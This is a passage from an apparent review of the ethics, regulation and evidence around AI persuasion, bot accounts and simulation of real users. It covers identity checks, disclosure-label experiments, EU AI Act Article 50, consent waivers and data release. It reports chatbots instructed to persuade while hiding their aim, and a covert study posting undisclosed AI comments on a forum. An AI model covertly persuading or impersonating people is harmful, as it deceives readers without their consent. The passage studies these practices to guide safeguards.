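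The checks work best against fully automated accounts. As in surveys, a verified person can still paste in text from a model. Goldstein and colleagues also point out that a well-funded operator can hire people to pass the checks. Verification might even help such an operator if readers trust verified accounts more.

Identity checks could exclude the millions of internet users who, according to Schroeder and colleagues, have no identity document, and real-name rules can endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest verified but anonymous posting. A separate organisation would check the person once and issue a digital credential, and the platform would learn only that its holder had passed the check. Repeating the check from time to time would make stolen accounts less useful. This could protect anonymity if the organisation kept no record of who used which credential,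 but it wouldn't help people who can't pass the check.

Excluding real people can bias a researcher's sample, just as false accounts do. In the earlier example, 160 of 400 residents (40%) supported a bus lane, and 50 false accounts raised the apparent share to 46.7% of accounts. Suppose verification removes all the false accounts but also 40 residents who have no passport or driving licence. People without a licence are more likely to take the bus, so 30 of the 40 might be supporters. Measured support would then be 130 of 360, or 36.1%. That is closer to the true 40%, but a few more missing supporters would cancel the improvement, and the views of the 40 excluded residents would not be counted.

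Proof of personhood is easiest to justify where officials count responses, as with public comments on proposed rules. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2021 US government study in which, at some agencies, up to 30% of the people contacted said they had not written the comment submitted under their name. An email asking each person to confirm their comment would catch many of these cases and exclude few people. An identity check is much harder to justify for a support forum, where people may write only because nobody knows who they are.

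### How labels and warnings affect readers

The last point of intervention is the reader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position and presented itself as outreach from a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants were randomly assigned to see no label, a label saying that the content was AI-generated, or the same label along with the chatbot's instructions.

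| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

After adjustment, the shifts with and without the AI label differed by 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). Adding the instructions to the label reduced the shift by 6.83 points (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). Every group was exposed to persuasion, so these differences between groups are more reliable than the shifts in the table.

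The label probably failed because participants learned nothing from it. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. The instructions gave participants new information, namely the chatbot's position, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. If the order to conceal caused most of the distrust, a campaign that openly stated its aim might lose less of its effect.

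Participants who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A health agency that honestly disclosed a chatbot's purpose might face the same reaction. Because a campaign could describe its instructions falsely, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to identify political adverts and name the sponsor but don't cover chatbots.

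A general warning about AI persuasion may protect people even if it doesn't reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were warned that people can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. Warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and the general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. In the second experiment, also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

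The estimate of "half" is less certain than that interval suggests. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, which would be about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments and issues differently, and the size of the change varied a lot across experiments and issues.

The two papers are more consistent than they first appear, because an AI label identifies the speaker, while the warning and the quoted instructions alert people that there may be a motive behind what it says. Neither paper shows how long this alertness lasts. Participants read the warning or disclosure just before talking with the model, and people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. Warnings could also make people resist accurate advice, such as a chatbot's correction of a false rumour. Goldstein and colleagues see a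 similar danger in media literacy campaigns, which might encourage people to dismiss any opponent as a bot.

None of these experiments tested readers who thought they were arguing with a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which models were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were arguing with a human or an AI. Labeling a forum comment as AI-written might therefore not weaken its arguments much, but it would still show readers that a life story like those on ChangeMyView was invented.

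### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. FEDIL's *AI Act update* notes an exception where this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. People and organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and certain published texts.

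Most of these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and all of them apply as of December 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers had until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market before August. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, and PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports that the code's requirement for compatible detection tools takes effect on 2 February 2027. Until then, checking a post against several companies' watermarks is likely to remain awkward.

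The labelling duty for text has a large gap. Stan points out that a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label, because the Act exempts text that a human has reviewed if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption makes sense for a newspaper that answers for its mistakes, but its readers won't learn from a label how much of it a model wrote.

Disclosure rules are harder to enforce against covert accounts. Someone who builds a system that poses as a nurse and chats with forum members would probably have to tell them it is an AI, since that isn't obvious from the context. But someone who intends to deceive is unlikely to do so voluntarily, and regulators can fine only operators they can identify and reach. The Zurich researchers, for example, posted undisclosed AI comments on ChangeMyView even though the forum already had a rule against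 them.

The duty to mark text can affect such an operator indirectly, because the model's provider adds the watermark whether or not the customer wants it. Someone with access to the right detector could trace a long, unedited post to that provider's model. A two-line comment would usually be too short to trace, and a comment from a downloaded model may carry no watermark.

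## Consent, ethics review and reporting rules for researchers

Universities commonly expect researchers who study people to submit their plans to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. The committee can stop a harmful study before it reaches anyone, whereas detectors and watermarks help only once the text exists. Standard application forms may not cover the questions raised by models that persuade or imitate people.

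### What a committee should ask

Suppose researchers want a model to argue for a bus lane on a town's discussion forum, in the style of actual residents. An ethics committee first needs to know whom this would deceive. The posts would mislead both the people who reply and those who only read. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can't control who encounters a bot's public posts.

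The ethics committee should then ask what each person agreed to. Someone might be happy to argue with a model but object to one that imitates her. In *HumanLM* (2026), a project on simulating users, paid workers had to agree that their writing could be published by the researchers. Their consent to publication doesn't obviously cover imitation.

The risk of impersonation also depends on what the researchers plan to release. Anyone who downloaded a set of models, each fine-tuned on one resident's data, could write as those residents, whereas a table of average opinion changes would be of little use to an impostor.

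Sen and colleagues compare studies that show people false messages with medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers with the lowest dose that will answer the research question. Social researchers could likewise limit how many false messages people see, how upsetting the messages are and how long the exposure lasts. The comparison is imperfect because doctors can isolate an infected volunteer, but nobody can contain a post that readers have already shared.

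The lowest useful dose is not always a small study, because a study that is too small deceives people without answering its question. Suppose one kind of reply changes 17% of minds and researchers hope that another changes 22%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the number of posts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 980.

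The Zurich team could use about 160 posts in each group on Reddit. With that many, the second kind would have to change about 30% of people's minds.

### When researchers may skip consent

Under the 2009 US federal rules that Sen and colleagues quote, a review board can waive consent on four conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and it must not be practical to carry out the study without the waiver. Researchers must give participants further information afterwards whenever appropriate.

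Sen and colleagues say that researchers who can't get individual consent should seek approval from the platform or its moderators and show that no less harmful method would work. They concede that some alternative nearly always exists, so they ask whether it would give knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism. Researchers can easily meet that standard, because hardly any substitute is as realistic as the forum itself. A committee would also need to ask whether the extra realism is worth the extra risk.

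| Design | What it can measure | Main weakness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting participants on a research platform | Change in opinion compared with a control group, and how long it lasts | People know they are in a study | False beliefs or distress that nobody corrects |
| Replay of past debates, with recruited raters | Whether a model's reply beats human replies to the same post | Raters may not hold the opinion under attack | Reuse of posts without the writers' agreement |
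| Field study agreed with a community | Behaviour in a real discussion | Notice may make members suspicious | Some members miss the notice |
| Covert field study | Behaviour of people who suspect nothing | Researchers can't measure opinions beforehand | Deception without consent, and lost trust |

In a replay study, raters can compare a model's reply with human replies from the same thread. Its advantage over a covert study is that it removes the problem of people choosing which threads to enter. Retraction Watch and Pursuit reported that OpenAI used this approach. But a rater can find an argument convincing without changing their own opinion.

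### Do only covert studies measure real behaviour?

People who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they would at home. Sen and colleagues note that a survey experiment can test whether misinformation shifts individual beliefs, but not how repeated exposure and a platform's algorithms drive its spread. The Zurich researchers maintained that asking for consent in advance was impractical. The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told The Washington Post (2025) that high social value can justify deception in research, but she called informed consent a cornerstone because it respects people's autonomy.

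Researchers can hide a great deal from people who have agreed to take part in a study. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a chatbot had a secret incentive to steer participants. A review board had authorised the deception, and the researchers revealed the incentive at the end of the session. Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) knew that they would talk to a chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but not which conversational strategies it would use. The researchers revealed these strategies in stages during an interview so that they could first record what participants had believed. They then let participants withdraw their data.

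In other experiments, researchers hid whether the persuader was a person or a model. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in 2026 with approval from an Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a similar experiment. Afterwards, participants learned which kind of persuader they had faced and the correct answers to the quiz questions they had discussed.

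Experiments that spread false beliefs can still warn participants of the risk. The consent form for the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that some information might be inaccurate. All participants whom the model had pushed towards a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

Researchers can ask a forum's moderators for permission, even though asking every user may be impractical. One reader of Retraction Watch's report argued that expecting a refusal is never a good reason not to ask. The reader also drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without learning its details. For example, forum members might agree that undisclosed models could post at some point in the coming year. This would make members somewhat more wary than usual, though many people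 already suspect that models post online. Sen and colleagues discuss a similar "broad consent".

One reader suggested that a covert study adds little harm if a forum is already full of bots. This argument would require evidence about the forum. Another reader objected to outsiders deciding that a community is too corrupt for its rules to matter.

None of these replies removes the effect of participants knowing they are in a study. But a covert study also loses information, because researchers can't ask people's opinions beforehand and can rarely find anonymous users again. Realism is therefore a weak reason to test covertly whether a model persuades people. It is a stronger reason to study covertly how claims spread through a large network, but such a study also deceives more people. Sen and colleagues suggest working with platforms to run experiments in restricted spaces first.

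### Simulating people from their public posts

Researchers who simulate social media users rarely ask the people they imitate for permission. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the X users in their data never explicitly consented to having models replicate how they communicate, and warn that someone could attribute invented posts to these users. People who post publicly accept that strangers will read their words, but this does not mean they accept that a program will write new ones. *FAVoR* (2026), a study of models that adapt to an author's style, likewise rejects treating public availability as blanket consent to imitation.

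Removing usernames only partly protects people's identities. Anyone can put a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find who wrote it, and a model that imitates a person well may reveal who that person is. In *AoIR Ethics in Action*, Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2026) describe similar concerns about re-identifying Wikipedia contributors.

Researchers can obtain consent when a study is small. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes simulators of people who use AI coding tools. Participants in its user study agreed to provide their recorded sessions, knowing that these would go to the companies running the models. The researchers then deleted the uploaded sessions and the profiles of each person's style. They warned that such simulators could imitate real users elsewhere without those users' knowledge, especially if researchers shared the profiles.

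Asking thousands of X users for consent would be difficult, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. Researchers could at least give public notice, let people opt out and exclude accounts that have since disappeared. Opting out works best before training, because deleting someone's posts from a data set does not remove what a trained model has already learned from them.

### What to release

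Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, describe a dilemma. Researchers have to compare a simulation with real individuals to show that it is realistic, but if the comparison succeeds, they have built replicas of those people. Münker and his colleagues published only aggregate statistics and withheld the data and models of individual users, accepting that this makes their results harder to replicate.

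*OdysSim* (2026) takes the more open approach. Its release includes a research-oriented licence and documents intended and discouraged uses. The researchers filtered personal information out of the training data and tell users to label the output as synthetic. The filtering protects people even if a user ignores the licence, but labelling depends on the user's honesty. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulators trained to be hard to tell from real users. It limits their intended purpose to studying aggregate behaviour, but this cannot prevent other uses.

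Withholding a model prevents less misuse when others can easily build a similar one. Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a single graphics processor, starting from a free model. Someone with similar data could do the same, so keeping the weights private protects the people in the data more than it stops impostors. But releasing a model fitted to one named person would give an impostor a ready-made tool. The *FAVoR* researchers withhold such author-specific weights, and they think anyone deploying such a system should need the imitated author's consent.

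Replication doesn't always require the original files. Another team could test whether past replies predict behaviour better than a written biography by running the published code on users who have consented. The team would need the original posts to check the exact scores, perhaps on a secure computer that lets approved researchers analyse the posts but not copy them. A small public test set from people who agreed to both publication and imitation would let everyone compare methods.

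Persuasion experiments involve less of a conflict because their results don't depend on copying a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their 2025 experiments and made all code and replication materials public.

### Deciding whether to simulate opinions at all

A simulation can also be too poor to be worth the effort. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks that researchers can run before paying for a large human survey. The paper tries the checks on nine models, which took the viewpoint of men, women or an average person and rated how harmful various claims were to particular groups.

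The first check is logical. If simulated men rate a claim 2 out of 6 on average and simulated women rate it 4, a simulated average of 5 is impossible for any mixture of the two. The average has to satisfy

average = q × men + (1 − q) × women, with q between 0 and 1.

A stricter version requires the same q for every claim on a topic. Suppose the averages for men, women and everyone are 2, 4 and 3 on one claim, and 3, 5 and 4.8 on the next. The first set of averages implies that half the population are men (q = 0.5), and the second implies that a tenth are (q = 0.1). Each set is possible on its own, but the two can't describe the same population.

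The second check compares differences between groups with what researchers already know. For example, men and women should agree that a circle is round but differ on claims about abortion.

No model passed the full assessment. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 met the looser logical test for at least 80% of claims, and 19 were consistent with a fixed q. GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate gender differences on uncontroversial topics, while newer models tended to understate real ones. On abortion, the gap between men and women simulated by GPT-5-mini was 1.89 points smaller than in a small human sample.

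Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. If a model gives men, women and the average person practically the same ratings, their order is random, and the average falls between the other two only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the model would fail the logical test because it shows almost no gender difference. The second check can also fail a model for a trivial error, such as GPT-4.1's gender gap of 0.12 points on the obvious claims. Researchers could avoid this by deciding in advance how large an error must be to matter.

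Fine-tuning a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings fixed the differences between groups but made the model less logically consistent on the looser test. Neumann and colleagues advise researchers to reconsider or abandon a simulation with such contradictions. Researchers still need to compare a model that passes with people, because its answers can be consistent and wrong. The second check also favours answers that match what researchers already believe, so a model could fail it by correctly predicting a result they did not expect.

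### Current guidance

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) published the most detailed recent guidance for surveys in May 2026. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, by its task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), separates required disclosures from "enhanced" ones. Researchers who use AI as an interviewer, respondent or analyst must describe what the AI did, whether and how people checked its work, and how many humans answered the survey. They generally don't have to disclose AI help with drafting questions or writing reports, since readers can judge both for themselves.

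Simulated respondents are not "participants" under these rules, and researchers may not call data from them a "poll" or a "survey". Researchers also shouldn't report a margin of error, because generating more answers would shrink it without making the model more accurate. The formula for a random sample of people would give a margin of about 4.4 points for 500 simulated answers and 0.4 for 50,000.

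The required disclosures don't include the model's name and version, the prompt or the settings, so they often won't be enough to repeat a study. The task force urges journals to make the enhanced disclosures, which include these details, a condition of publication. It was developing an online tool that should let researchers complete the checklist in a few minutes.

The main guidelines for research on online communities come from the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR). In August 2026, the association's history of these guidelines ran from 2002 to version 3.0 in 2019 and mentioned no later version (AoIR, 2026). The guidelines cover AI but predate language models that can hold a convincing debate. The association's newer guide to risky research offers help with assessing risk and responding to harassment and surveillance (AoIR, 2025).

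Behavioural scientists can use the GUIDE-LLM checklist, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The version in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers every stage from generating hypotheses to writing the paper, so it is broader than AAPOR's required list. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a completed copy. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a checklist and a preregistration template.

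For annotation, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* recommends publishing the codebook and explaining how changes to the prompt affected the output. It concedes that this doesn't prevent anyone from choosing a prompt because of the result it gives.

### Which rules bind anyone

AAPOR members agree to follow its Code, which the task force says includes the required disclosures. The task force's enhanced disclosures and principles for protecting participants are voluntary, and it sets no requirements for the companies that supply panels and survey software. GUIDE-LLM and the guidelines for internet research are binding only where a university, funder or journal adopts them.

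NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist, which includes a question about safeguards for releasing risky models and data. Authors can answer that the question doesn't apply. A preprint of *PrivacySIM* (2026), a study of simulated privacy behaviour, includes the checklist with the answer to that question still marked "TODO".

The Zurich ethics committee could only advise, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. But the US consent rules are legally binding when participating federal agencies conduct or fund research on people, except for exempt categories of research.

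Data-protection law can apply regardless of what an ethics committee advises, and it can cover public posts. Zurich's data protection commissioner could therefore raise the profiling of Reddit users, as SWI swissinfo.ch reported. Platforms' terms of use also bind their users by contract. Sen and colleagues warn that violating these terms could break a US computer crime law, but they rely on a 2014 source, and the Supreme Court interpreted that law more narrowly in 2021.

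Companies can often test persuasive systems on their customers without approval from an ethics committee. After the Reddit experiment, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research called for transparency about all experiments on the public, whoever runs them. Its statement, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), names a Minnesota law on social media manipulation as a possible model. The coalition thinks companies are probably running many more unethical experiments of this kind, but it gives no figures.

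### Research uses and their safeguards

The evidence for the main safeguards is uneven:

| Research use | Possible misuse | Main safeguard | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion experiments | Covert persuasion of the public | Consent and debriefing | Partly: a correction reversed belief in conspiracy theories |
| Simulation of real users | Invented statements under real names | Withholding data and individual models | No known test of whether this prevents imitation |
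| Analysis of online posts | False accounts that inflate support | Looking for coordinated accounts | Little: companies count only the accounts they catch |
| Online opinion surveys | Machine respondents | Identity and behaviour checks | Yes for single surveys, but not for long-term panel monitoring |
| Simulated opinion samples | Model output presented as a poll | Quality checks and clear labels | The checks exposed failures in all nine models; the labels are untested |
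| Text annotation | Choosing a model or prompt for its result | Preregistration and a random human-labelled sample | Yes for corrections using human labels, with mixed results |
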